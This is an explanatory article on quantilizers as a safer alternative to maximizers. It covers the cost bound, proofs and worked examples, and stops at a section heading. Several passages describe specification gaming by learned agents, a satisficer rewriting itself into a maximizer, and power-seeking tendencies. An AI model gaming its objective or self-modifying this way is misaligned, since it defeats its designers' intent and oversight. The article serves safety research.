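# Quantilizers and the bound on their expected cost relative to a base distribution

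## The problem quantilizers were proposed for

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions, intended for artificial agents whose designers have not managed to write down everything they care about. The agent scores the possible actions and picks one at random from the top-scoring portion of a set of fairly ordinary ones, such as those a person in its place might take, rather than taking the highest-scoring action of all. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, proposed the idea in a forum post of 28 September 2015, the earliest entry on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, Taylor's paper on the idea, was announced by MIRI that November and appeared at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence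 in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016.

LessWrong's editors call the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. That seems fair, since it is interesting mostly for what one can prove about it, and the proofs use only a few ideas.

### Maximizers and what they leave out

An action is whatever the agent selects in a single choice, which may be one move or an entire plan. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of an action. The action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For example, a plan that is equally likely to yield a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A maximizer would be hard to object to if its utility function captured everything its designers wanted.

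Taylor's example of how this goes wrong, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, is an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. To illustrate with invented numbers, a sensible portfolio might have an expected profit of $1 million, a cleverer one $3 million, and a scheme that bets against the market and then sets off a panic $50 million. The maximizer picks the panic because it gives the crash zero weight, so nothing offsets the extra $47 million.

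The agent made no mistake about the facts, and it forecast the profit correctly. Greater skill would only have made matters worse, since a less skilled trader would never have found the scheme.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), a research agenda, quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system optimizing an objective that covers only some of the variables will often push the rest to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and the agent's objective counts only some of them. If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends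 up at its lowest possible level.

The proof is that if an attribute missing from the score were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that does count. This would raise the agent's score, so it had not finished optimizing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can sum to at most 100, a cap that represents the users' limited attention. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An agent that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and drops the others to their floor. If the floor is zero, the total is about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the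 process step by step, true utility rose at first, so anyone who checked on the system early would have seen it working. True utility then levelled off and fell, finishing below its starting point whichever pair of attributes they gave the agent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a missing attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. The harm depends on how low that minimum is, which for a stock market is low, and on whether gains in other attributes can make up for the loss. Their second theorem covers the bad case. It assumes that, for any level of true utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can change without limit while true utility stays at or above that level. Then, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective drives true utility below any given level.

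This problem can arise even when the agent is not very capable. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases from ordinary machine learning. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew long legs and fell over.

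### Goodhart's law at the top of the ranking

Economists call a general version of the problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The famous wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four of the mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers. The mildest is regression to the mean. Basketball players picked by height alone will be better than average, but less good than their height suggested. The quantilizer addresses another mechanism, extremal Goodhart, in which the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range of actions, but strong optimization pushes the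 agent out of that range, where the relation no longer holds. Taylor made the connection to Goodhart's law in a second post, which LessWrong dates to 9 January 2016, using paperclip factories as the example. Among ordinary factories, the ones that make more paperclips are generally more useful to their owners, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably a catastrophe. This would not show up in data on ordinary factories, and Demski and Garrabrant likewise stress that weak optimization may show no sign of trouble.

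*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a simple model in which a measure equals the true goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. It examines whether, among the top fraction of options by the measure, a higher measure still goes with more of the goal. The answer depends on how often large errors occur. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation within this group weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation at the top becomes negative, and stricter selection makes outcomes worse by the true goal.

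The gap between the two cases is large. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, if a measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, using it to select anything stricter than the top 14% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under the bell curve, by their corresponding rule, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative down to roughly the top two in a hundred billion.

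*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the correlation between the score and the goal disappears while the goal keeps improving. A designer who knows only that the two agree well over everyday cases cannot tell which situation applies, because that depends on the shape of the error's tail, where there are the fewest examples to learn from.

### Satisficing, and what it leaves open

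An obvious remedy is to have the agent try less hard. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in 1956 for choosing any option above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI designers might build agents this way.

Capping an agent's utility does not make it mild. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* page describes an agent whose job is to paint one car pink, with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but a maximizer still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and it might paint every car it can reach to raise its chance of success. A satisficer in the proper sense puts the threshold on expected utility instead, and accepts any plan above, say, 0.95. It could accept a plan to paint the car and go home, but it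 could also accept a plan to paint every car within reach, since that plan's expected utility of 0.99999999 is above the threshold too.

The satisficing rule doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent takes, so in practice the choice depends on the order in which the agent considers plans. Taylor et al. remark that satisficing would work fine if the agent considered easy plans before extreme ones. They then imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and because that plan meets the requirement, the search would stop there. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

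Stuart Armstrong took the point further in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximizer does at least as well by the utility function as a satisficer would, so one simple way for an agent that can rewrite itself to meet its threshold is to become a maximizer. A commenter gave an example in which this is the only way. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 immediately or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10, which would raise her expected total to exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

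Other readers objected that a satisficer already over its threshold has no reason to change anything. Armstrong replied that such an agent is indifferent and needs some way to break the tie. "Want" is therefore too strong a word for most cases, but the underlying problem remains. By 2015 Armstrong was saying that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. A threshold separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones but doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes.

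### The base distribution and the unknown cost

Taylor proposes specifying in advance how likely the agent is to take each acceptable action, using probabilities from a source that people already have some reason to trust.

That source is the base distribution, written γ (gamma), which assigns a probability to every action the agent could take. MIRI suggests setting each action's probability according to how likely a human would be to take it. For the trading agent, γ would put most of its weight on the ordinary things traders do and very little on engineering a panic. The actions only need to be trustworthy on average, so nobody has to inspect them one by one, and some may be terrible. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The person picking will very probably be fine, even without knowing which apple is rotten.

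Carey uses the example of a teacher to explain why human behaviour should reveal what a stated objective leaves out. A good teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions, but the demonstrations then have to show them. Similarly, traders do not usually write "avoid a crash" into their objectives, but they mostly avoid crashes anyway.

Besides γ, the setup includes a utility estimate U, which the agent uses to rank its actions. U is the flawed objective from the earlier examples, which counts profit and ignores the market. The aim is to get useful work out of U despite its gaps, so it does not need to be repaired.

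The gaps themselves go into an unknown cost, c. It attaches to each action a harm of zero or more, which U does not count and the agent cannot see. Taylor's example of such a cost is the shortfall in true utility compared with doing nothing. Write V for the true utility function, the one the designers would have used had they been able to write it down. Then

c(a) = max{0, E[V(do nothing)] − E[V(a)]},

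where E stands for the expected value. If doing nothing is worth 0 and an honest trade is worth 2, the trade's cost is zero. If setting off a panic is worth −1,000, its cost is 1,000. An action much better than doing nothing also costs zero, the same as one that is barely better, so c records harm and gives no credit for benefits.

Suppose that one in every 100,000 plans drawn from γ sets off a panic, and that no other plan is worse than doing nothing. An agent that imitates people by sampling from γ has an expected cost of 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01. The maximizer chooses a plan that sets off a panic, so its expected cost is 1,000, which is 100,000 times as much. The imitator is safe enough, but it earns no more than people do, and a designer who wanted only that would not need U.

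A quantilizer is a compromise between maximizing U and sampling from γ. It favours actions that U ranks highly, but it can raise the probability of any single action above what γ gave it only by a limited factor. This is also MIRI's answer to the worry about self-rewriting agents. An agent that only has to clear a threshold could do so by building a maximizer. A quantilizer will seldom do this, but only if γ gives little probability to handing one's decisions to a maximizer.

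Taylor proved that an agent that quantilizes over the top fraction q of the base distribution has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, whatever the unknown cost is. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility under the agent's own estimate U.

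## How a quantilizer chooses an action

Both of these results depend on exactly how the agent divides its probability among the highest-ranked actions. The designer chooses q, which is above 0 and at most 1, and the agent then does the following:

1. Estimate the expected utility U of every action, and rank the actions from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If an action would take the total past q, include only as much of its probability as brings the total to q.
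3. Divide every included probability by q. They added up to q before, so now they add up to 1.
4. Pick one action at random, using these new probabilities.

### An example with five actions

Suppose an agent has five possible actions, A to E. People in its position usually take A or B, which score poorly on U, and take E, the highest-scoring action, one time in 50. An agent that samples from γ unchanged has an expected utility of 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.08 × 6 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.48.

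With q = 0.2, the agent starts with E, which has a base probability of 0.02, and then adds D, which brings the total to 0.10. C has a base probability of 0.20, but only 0.10 remains, so the agent includes half of C. Dividing by 0.2 gives E a probability of 0.1, D 0.4 and C 0.5, and the expected utility rises to 5.4. With q = 0.1, E and D fill the top fraction exactly. Their probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected utility is 6.8.

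| Action | Utility estimate U | Base probability γ | Probability at q = 0.2 | Probability at q = 0.1 | Probability at q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 2.48 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 10 |

D is four times as likely as E under γ, and remains so at q = 0.2 and q = 0.1, even though E scores higher. U determines which actions are in the top q fraction of γ's probability mass. Actions that fall entirely within that fraction keep the relative odds they had under γ.

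### The formal definition

Let H(a) be the total base probability of all the actions ranked above a. The probability that a q-quantilizer takes action a is

Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if H(a) + γ(a) ≤ q;

Q(a) = (q − H(a))/q, if H(a) < q < H(a) + γ(a);

Q(a) = 0, if H(a) ≥ q.

The middle line applies to the action at the boundary, which is C when q = 0.2. Since H(C) is 0.10, the quantilizer chooses C with probability (0.2 − 0.10)/0.2 = 0.5, which is 2.5 times C's base probability. It chooses D and E at five times their base probabilities.

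The agent has to split the boundary action because including or excluding all of it would change q. If the agent included all of C, the total would be 0.30, and dividing by 0.3 to get proper probabilities would make it a 0.3-quantilizer. If it left C out, it would be a 0.1-quantilizer, and D and E would be ten times as likely as under γ instead of five times.

Carey states the same definition using a threshold, the lowest score such that the base probability of scoring higher is at most q. Actions scoring above the threshold get probability γ(a)/q, and the action at the threshold gets the remaining probability. At q = 0.2 the threshold is 4, C's score, because the actions scoring above 4 have a total base probability of 0.10, and with any lower threshold the total would be at least 0.30. At q = 0.1 the threshold is also 4, but D and E receive all the probability, so C gets none.

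Ties matter only at the boundary. Suppose C is two actions, C1 with a base probability of 0.15 and C2 with 0.05, and both score 4. At q = 0.2 they share 0.10. Carey, following Taylor's paper, allows any order among tied actions. If C1 comes first, it takes the whole 0.10 and gets a final probability of 0.5, while C2 gets 0. If C2 comes first, each gets 0.25. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, avoid this arbitrary choice by dividing the remainder in proportion to base probability, as Taylor had done in 2015. This gives C1 a probability of 0.375 and C2 a probability of 0.125.

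The expected utility is 5.4 however the tie is broken. But two actions with the same score may differ in ways U doesn't measure, so the proportional split seems preferable because it keeps their relative probabilities the same as under γ.

### From imitation to maximization

At q = 1, the agent includes every action in the ranking and divides their probabilities under γ by 1. The result is γ itself, so the agent imitates the base distribution and U has no effect.

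As q shrinks, the quantilizer chooses from fewer actions. In the example, any q of 0.02 or less leaves only E, because E's base probability is enough to fill the top fraction by itself. The panic plans have a total probability of one in 100,000 under γ, so if they rank highest, the trading agent will always set off a panic when q is at or below that value.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, accordingly describes a 0-quantilizer as a utility maximizer. This is shorthand, since q = 0 would mean dividing by zero. Carey instead takes the limit as q approaches 0, in which the quantilizer chooses the best action that has nonzero probability under γ. Suppose there is a sixth action, F, with a utility of 1,000 and a base probability of zero. A maximizer would always take F, but a quantilizer never would, however small q is, because F contributes nothing to the running total.

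If the actions form a continuum, the agent may never quite become a maximizer. Suppose it chooses a number between 0 and 1, the utility is the number itself, and γ is uniform over that range. A 0.1-quantilizer picks uniformly from the numbers between 0.9 and 1, and a 0.001-quantilizer from those between 0.999 and 1. Each number has probability zero, so there is no boundary action to split.

### A fraction of probability

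The "top 20%" of a 0.2-quantilizer is measured by base probability, not by number of actions. With five actions, an agent that picked from the top fifth of the list would always take E, while the quantilizer takes E one time in ten.

Counting also makes the result depend on how finely one divides the actions. Suppose there are 1,000 trivially different ways of doing E, each with a base probability of 0.00002. The list now has 1,004 entries, and the top fifth consists entirely of versions of E. The quantilizer still gives E a total probability of 0.1 at q = 0.2, because the base probabilities of the 1,000 versions still add up to 0.02.

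A quantilizer can therefore pass over a strange plan that U ranks first. MIRI gives the example of an agent whose goal is to cure cancer. One way to lower cancer rates is to raise the rate of some other fatal illness, and a badly written U might rank this plan first. The plan would then be in the top q fraction, but if people almost never do such things, it has very little probability under γ, and the agent will rarely choose it unless q is also very small.

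The two ways of counting agree if γ is uniform, meaning that every action has the same base probability. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about quantilizers assumes a uniform γ. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Pac-Man survives in the top-ranked ending in four of the six possible rankings of these three endings. A quantilizer with a uniform γ and q = 1/3 takes the top-ranked ending, so it stays alive under most rankings, as a maximizer would. The theorem extends this result to larger sets of outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli interpret it as a tendency to seek power, since staying alive keeps more options open. The theorem does not cover a γ modelled on people, which may give a large set of options very little probability.

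### Why only the ranking matters

For a fixed q, the agent uses utilities only to rank its actions. If E scored 10 million instead of 10, the probabilities at q = 0.2 would still be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* accordingly defines a quantilizer using only a base distribution, a quantile and an ordering over outputs.

An error in U's scores therefore affects the choice only if it changes the order of the actions. Overrating E a millionfold changes nothing, because E already ranks first. If U mistakenly gave A a score of 11, A would move to the top, and a 0.2-quantilizer would choose it every time, because A's base probability of 0.40 more than fills the top 0.2.

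A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so the utilities assigned to uncertain outcomes still affect the ranking. A plan that is equally likely to yield 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5 and ranks between C and D. If the better outcome were worth 14, the plan would have an expected utility of 7 and rank above D.

### Approximating a quantilizer by sampling

The procedure so far requires a list of every action with its base probability. Such a list is easy to make for five actions but infeasible for, for example, every business plan a person could write. A designer might instead be able to draw samples from γ. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing and then prompting it to describe how a good person would go about the task. Each description is one sample, and the designer never needs to know its probability.

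The agent draws N samples, scores each with U, sorts them and picks one at random from the top qN. Take the five actions again, with N = 1,000 and q = 0.1. The samples will include about 20 Es and 80 Ds, which roughly fill the top 100 places, so a random pick is E about 20% of the time, as under the exact rule. The agent has to keep the duplicates, because the number of copies is its only information about how likely each action is. If it deleted them, it would have one entry per action and would be counting actions again.

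The match is imperfect because the combined number of Ds and Es varies from batch to batch. When a batch has fewer than 100, some Cs get into the top 100. The agent therefore takes C about 4% of the time, though an exact 0.1-quantilizer never would. With N = 100 it takes C about 12% of the time, and with N = 10,000 about 1%.

These errors never raise an action's probability above 1/q times its base probability, provided the samples come from γ and qN is a whole number. On average, Nγ(a) of the samples are action a, and the agent picks any particular sample with probability at most 1/(qN), so it chooses a with probability at most γ(a)/q. This holds even for the smallest possible batch, N = 1/q, where the top group is a single sample and the method is the best-of-N sampling that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes for language models.

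Sampling takes a lot of computation when q is small, because the agent discards most of the plans it generates. It needs 1/q draws on average to get one sample from the top fraction q, and for each draw it has to generate a complete plan and estimate its utility. Getting 100 candidates takes about 1,000 draws at q = 0.1 and 100 million at q = 0.000001.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* compares the number of samples the agent must draw with the number of bits of selection it gets, where each bit halves the fraction of samples that qualify. Selecting from the top thousandth takes about 10 bits and from the top millionth about 20, so going from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the number of samples by about 1,000. The post concludes that quantilizing this way probably can't compete with training a bigger model for longer.

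An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times can save some of this work by estimating the threshold once from a large batch, then drawing samples one at a time for each decision until one passes. In the example with q = 0.2, it would accept every D and E, accept each C with probability 1/2, and reject every A and B. If the threshold is right, this reproduces the exact probabilities. It still takes an average of 1/q draws per decision, which is five here. Searching directly for high-scoring plans would be faster, but it might not return them in the proportions γ gives them.

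A designer can also do the filtering before training. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that if the training data already include scores, a designer can ask the trained model for actions whose score is in the top 5%. Carey did something similar with recordings of people controlling simple simulations. In one simulation, of a hopping robot, the flawed score was how far the robot leaned forward. Carey trained neural networks to copy the runs with the highest scores, so the finished agent did not need to draw and discard samples.

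Carey had 3,835 runs of the hopping robot, recorded in around four hours total, and the top 1% is about 38 runs. A network trained on so few examples only approximates the quantilizer's probabilities, and Carey warns that it may perform worse than the theory guarantees.

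## The bound on expected unknown cost

Taylor's first theorem concerns an exact quantilizer, one whose probabilities match the formula for Q(a). Write E_γ[c] for the expected unknown cost of sampling from the base distribution, which is the sum of γ(a) × c(a) over all actions. Write E_Q[c] for the same sum with Q(a) in place of γ(a). Then, for every cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

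According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The designer chooses q, and so knows the multiple in advance, even without knowing what c is.

### Why the bound holds

The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For an action entirely inside the top fraction, Q(a) is exactly γ(a)/q, and for an action entirely outside it, Q(a) is 0. The boundary action, which is only partly inside, has probability (q − H(a))/q, where H(a) is the total base probability of the actions above it. Including all of the boundary action would take the total past q, so q − H(a) is less than γ(a), and dividing by q gives Q(a) < γ(a)/q. Carey proves the same lemma in much the same way.

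The second step is to multiply both sides by c(a) and sum over all actions. This gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q, which is the theorem. This step requires costs to be nonnegative, because multiplying by a negative c(a) would reverse the inequality.

There is another way to see it, which may be more intuitive. Imagine drawing from γ in two stages. With probability q, draw an action from the quantilizer's distribution, and otherwise draw from R, the distribution over whatever probability remains. The combined result is γ again, so

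E_γ[c] = q × E_Q[c] + (1 − q) × E_R[c].

The last term cannot be negative, so E_γ[c] is at least q times E_Q[c]. If γ describes how people act, the actions of a 0.1-quantilizer make up one tenth of people's actions, by probability. The average cost of people's actions must therefore be at least a tenth of the average cost of the quantilizer's actions.

The second step of the proof uses neither U nor the ranking, so it applies to any policy (a rule that gives each action a probability) as long as no action's probability ratio exceeds 1/q. The guarantee therefore also covers the sampling approximation. If a saboteur wrote U to rank the most harmful actions first, the quantilizer would favour those actions, but its expected cost would still be at most 1/q times the base distribution's. U determines how useful the agent is and how far below the limit its expected cost falls.

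### Costs on the five actions

In the example with actions A to E, the unknown cost can fall on different actions while the base distribution's expected cost stays at 1. For instance, a cost of 50 on E gives an expected cost of 1, because people take E one time in 50. The table gives the expected cost for each agent.

| Unknown cost | Sampling from γ | q = 0.2 (limit 5) | q = 0.1 (limit 10) | Maximizer |
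|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on E | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 12.5 on D | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 on C | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on every action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the highest-scoring action is the harmful one, which is the case quantilizers are meant for. The maximizer's expected cost is 50. The 0.1-quantilizer takes E one time in five, so its expected cost is 10.

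In the second row the maximizer is safer because it never takes D. The theorem bounds the quantilizer's expected cost only relative to the base distribution, and for some costs a quantilizer does worse than a maximizer. But the maximizer's expected cost has no comparable bound if the cost is on E.

In the fourth row, by contrast, the harm comes from A, a common human action that scores poorly. Neither quantilizer takes A, so both are safer than imitating people in this case.

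### When the bound is exact and when it is slack

In the two-stage picture, a quantilizer's expected cost reaches the limit when E_R[c] is zero, meaning that all of the cost falls within the top fraction. At q = 0.2, this is true of a cost on E or D but not of a cost on C, because half of C's base probability is in the remainder. For a cost on C, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore 2.5, while the limit is 5.

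For some values of q, no cost can reach the limit. At q = 0.01, the theorem allows a hundredfold increase, but the agent always takes E, so E's probability ratio is only 1/0.02 = 50. A cost of 50 on E gives an expected cost of 50, half of the 100 that the theorem allows. Reducing q further does not change the agent's behavior. In general, the largest probability ratio is exactly 1/q if the top-ranked action has a base probability of at most q. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by that action's base probability.

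The trading agent shows the same pattern if the panic plans rank highest. Its base distribution sets off a panic one time in 100,000, at a cost of 1,000. At q = 0.01, the agent sets off a panic one time in 1,000, so its expected cost is 1, exactly 100 times the base distribution's. At q = 0.00001, a panic is certain and the expected cost is 1,000. At q = 0.000001, the theorem's bound is 10,000, but the expected cost remains 1,000 because the agent can't do worse than always causing a panic.

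The panic plans rank highest because U doesn't account for the crash. The flaw that makes them harmful therefore also puts them in the top fraction, so the exact cases are not just coincidences. A designer who worries about this kind of flaw should probably expect a cost close to the limit.

### Which policies have the guarantee

Taylor also proved the converse, that a policy has the cost guarantee only if its probability ratio never exceeds 1/q. For example, an agent that always takes D, the second-highest-scoring action, lacks the guarantee for q = 0.1 because its ratio for D is 1/0.08 = 12.5. If the unknown cost is 12.5 on D and zero elsewhere, the base distribution's expected cost is 1 and the agent's is 12.5, which is above the guarantee's limit of 10.

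The general proof works the same way. Let P be a policy that has the guarantee for some q, and suppose that it nevertheless gives some action a* more than γ(a*)/q. Taylor's construction puts all the cost on that action, with

c(a*) = 1/γ(a*), and c(a) = 0 for every other action.

The base distribution's expected cost is γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1, and the policy's is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q. This violates the guarantee, so no such action can exist.

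If the base probability of a* is zero, the formula would divide by zero, but a simpler argument works. If a* has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the base distribution's expected cost is 0 and the policy's is positive, so no multiple of the first can bound the second. Raising the cost of a* can make the policy's expected cost arbitrarily large while the base distribution's stays at 0.

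This matters most when the actions form a continuum. Suppose the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and γ is uniform. An agent that always picks the same number, even 0.5, has no guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer avoids the problem because it spreads its choice over the top tenth of the range, where its probability density is 10 times that of γ.

The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that this also rules out a popular compromise, in which an agent maximizes the sum of U and a bonus for actions that are common under γ. Even with the bonus, the agent still chooses one fixed action, so it can incur unlimited loss. Carey raises the same objection to published methods that combine imitation with reinforcement learning in a weighted sum.

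A cost that falls on one exact number and none of its neighbours seems artificial, so the continuous case overstates the practical danger. But if the cost instead covers a narrow band around the chosen number, and that band has a base probability of one in a million, an agent that always picks a number inside it still multiplies the expected cost by a million.

Together, the theorem and its converse show that the cost guarantee, which covers infinitely many possible costs, holds exactly when the policy's largest probability ratio relative to the base distribution is small enough. A policy that fails this condition may still be harmless, since the actual cost may fall on other actions, but it has no protection if the cost falls on an action it takes far more often than the base distribution does.

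Learned approximations can easily fail the condition. Suppose a neural network trained to imitate the top 1% of human demonstrations assigns a probability of 0.001 to an action no demonstrator would ever take. This error is small by most standards, but it makes the largest ratio infinite.

### The probability of a catastrophe

The theorem also limits how likely a quantilizer is to do any particular kind of thing. Take any set of actions, such as all the plans that set off a panic, and give each of them a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. The expected cost is then the probability of choosing from that set. So for any such set B,

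Q(B) ≤ γ(B)/q.

If catastrophic plans have a combined base probability of one in a million, a 0.001-quantilizer chooses a catastrophic plan with probability at most one in a thousand. At q = 0.000001 the limit is 1, which every probability satisfies.

Grouping actions this way does not weaken the bound. The probability ratio of a set is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their base probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of those ratios.

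Many plans risk catastrophe without making it certain. The bound covers these too if c(a) is the probability that action a ends in catastrophe. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 carries a one-in-1,000 risk and the rest carry none. The base probability of catastrophe is again one in a million. If the risky plans are the highest-scoring, a 0.001-quantilizer always chooses one of them, and the probability of catastrophe is one in 1,000, which again equals the bound.

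### An average, and a multiple

The theorem bounds the expected cost but not the cost of any single choice. If E has a cost of 50, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is 10, but each choice costs either 0 or 50. The quantilizer incurs the cost of 50 one time in five, which is less often than the maximizer does, but the cost is just as large.

The limit is also relative. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times the base distribution's, so if the base distribution's is a million, the quantilizer's could be ten million. To get an absolute limit, the designer needs to estimate the cost of sampling from γ, but c is unknown by assumption. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would make this estimate but don't answer.

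For harms that people would recognize when they saw them, the designer could estimate a limit on the base probability by counting how often they occur in samples from the base distribution. If n independent samples contain no instance of an event, one can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n, so ruling out a base probability above one in a million would take around three million samples. If Carey's 3,835 hopping-robot runs were independent samples and none contained a given kind of accident, one could be about 95% confident that its base probability was below about 0.08%, and that its probability under a 0.01-quantilizer was below about 8%. That limit is not very reassuring if the accident is serious, and counting can't help with a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

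### Rényi divergence of order infinity

Information theory already has a measure based on the largest probability ratio. Alfréd Rényi introduced a family of divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution departs from another, and van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect their main properties. Each divergence has an order α. For a finite list of actions, and any positive α except 1, the divergence of a policy P from γ is

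D_α(P‖γ) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ P(a)^α γ(a)^(1−α),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all actions. As α increases, the actions with the largest ratios P(a)/γ(a) increasingly dominate the sum. In the limit only the largest ratio matters, and

D_∞(P‖γ) = ln max P(a)/γ(a).

A policy therefore has the cost guarantee exactly when its Rényi divergence of order infinity from γ is at most ln(1/q). At q = 0.1 this is ln 10, or about 2.3. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that this divergence is also the logarithm of the largest ratio, over all events, of an event's probability under the policy to its probability under γ, so the guarantee is equivalent to the result about catastrophes.

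Statisticians who work on data compression call the same quantity the worst-case regret. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits to record an event with probability p, so common actions get short descriptions. Suppose someone records a 0.1-quantilizer's choices using a code designed for people's choices. Recording D takes 3.64 bits, whereas a code designed for the quantilizer would take 0.32. For E the figures are 5.64 and 2.32. The excess in both cases is log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits.

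By the data processing inequality, if the same random process turns actions into outcomes under both distributions, the divergence between the outcome distributions is no larger than the divergence between the action distributions. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore makes no outcome more than 10 times as likely as the base distribution does, provided that an action has the same chances of leading to each outcome whether the agent or a person takes it.

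The same inequality implies that merging actions into broad categories when checking a policy can hide a large ratio. For example, if a policy always picks the same one of the 1,000 versions of E, each with a base probability of 0.00002, its ratio is 50 when the versions are counted together as E but 50,000 when they are counted separately. The second figure is the relevant one if the chosen version is much more harmful than the others.

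The most familiar member of the family is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has order 1. It is the average of ln(P(a)/γ(a)), weighted by the policy's own probabilities, whereas the divergence of order infinity is the maximum. The two divergences are equal for a quantilizer whose top fraction ends exactly between two actions, because every action it can take has the same ratio. At q = 0.1 both are about 2.3. At q = 0.2, where the agent has to split C, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 1.26 and the divergence of order infinity is 1.61.

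Other policies can have a small Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base distribution γ and still have a much higher expected cost. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a million under γ, and an agent takes it 1% of the time and otherwise samples from the rest of γ. The agent's divergence from γ is only about 0.08, so by this measure it is much closer to γ than the 0.1-quantilizer is. But it takes that action 10,000 times as often as γ does. If the unknown cost falls only on that action, the agent's expected cost is 10,000 times that of γ, compared with at most 10 times for the quantilizer.

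## Why no other policy with the same bound gets more expected utility

A policy has the cost guarantee exactly when it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution γ does. Many policies meet this condition, including sampling from γ unchanged, which meets it for every q but doesn't use U. By Taylor's optimality theorem, no policy P with P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a has a higher expected utility than the q-quantilizer.

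### Filling the best actions first

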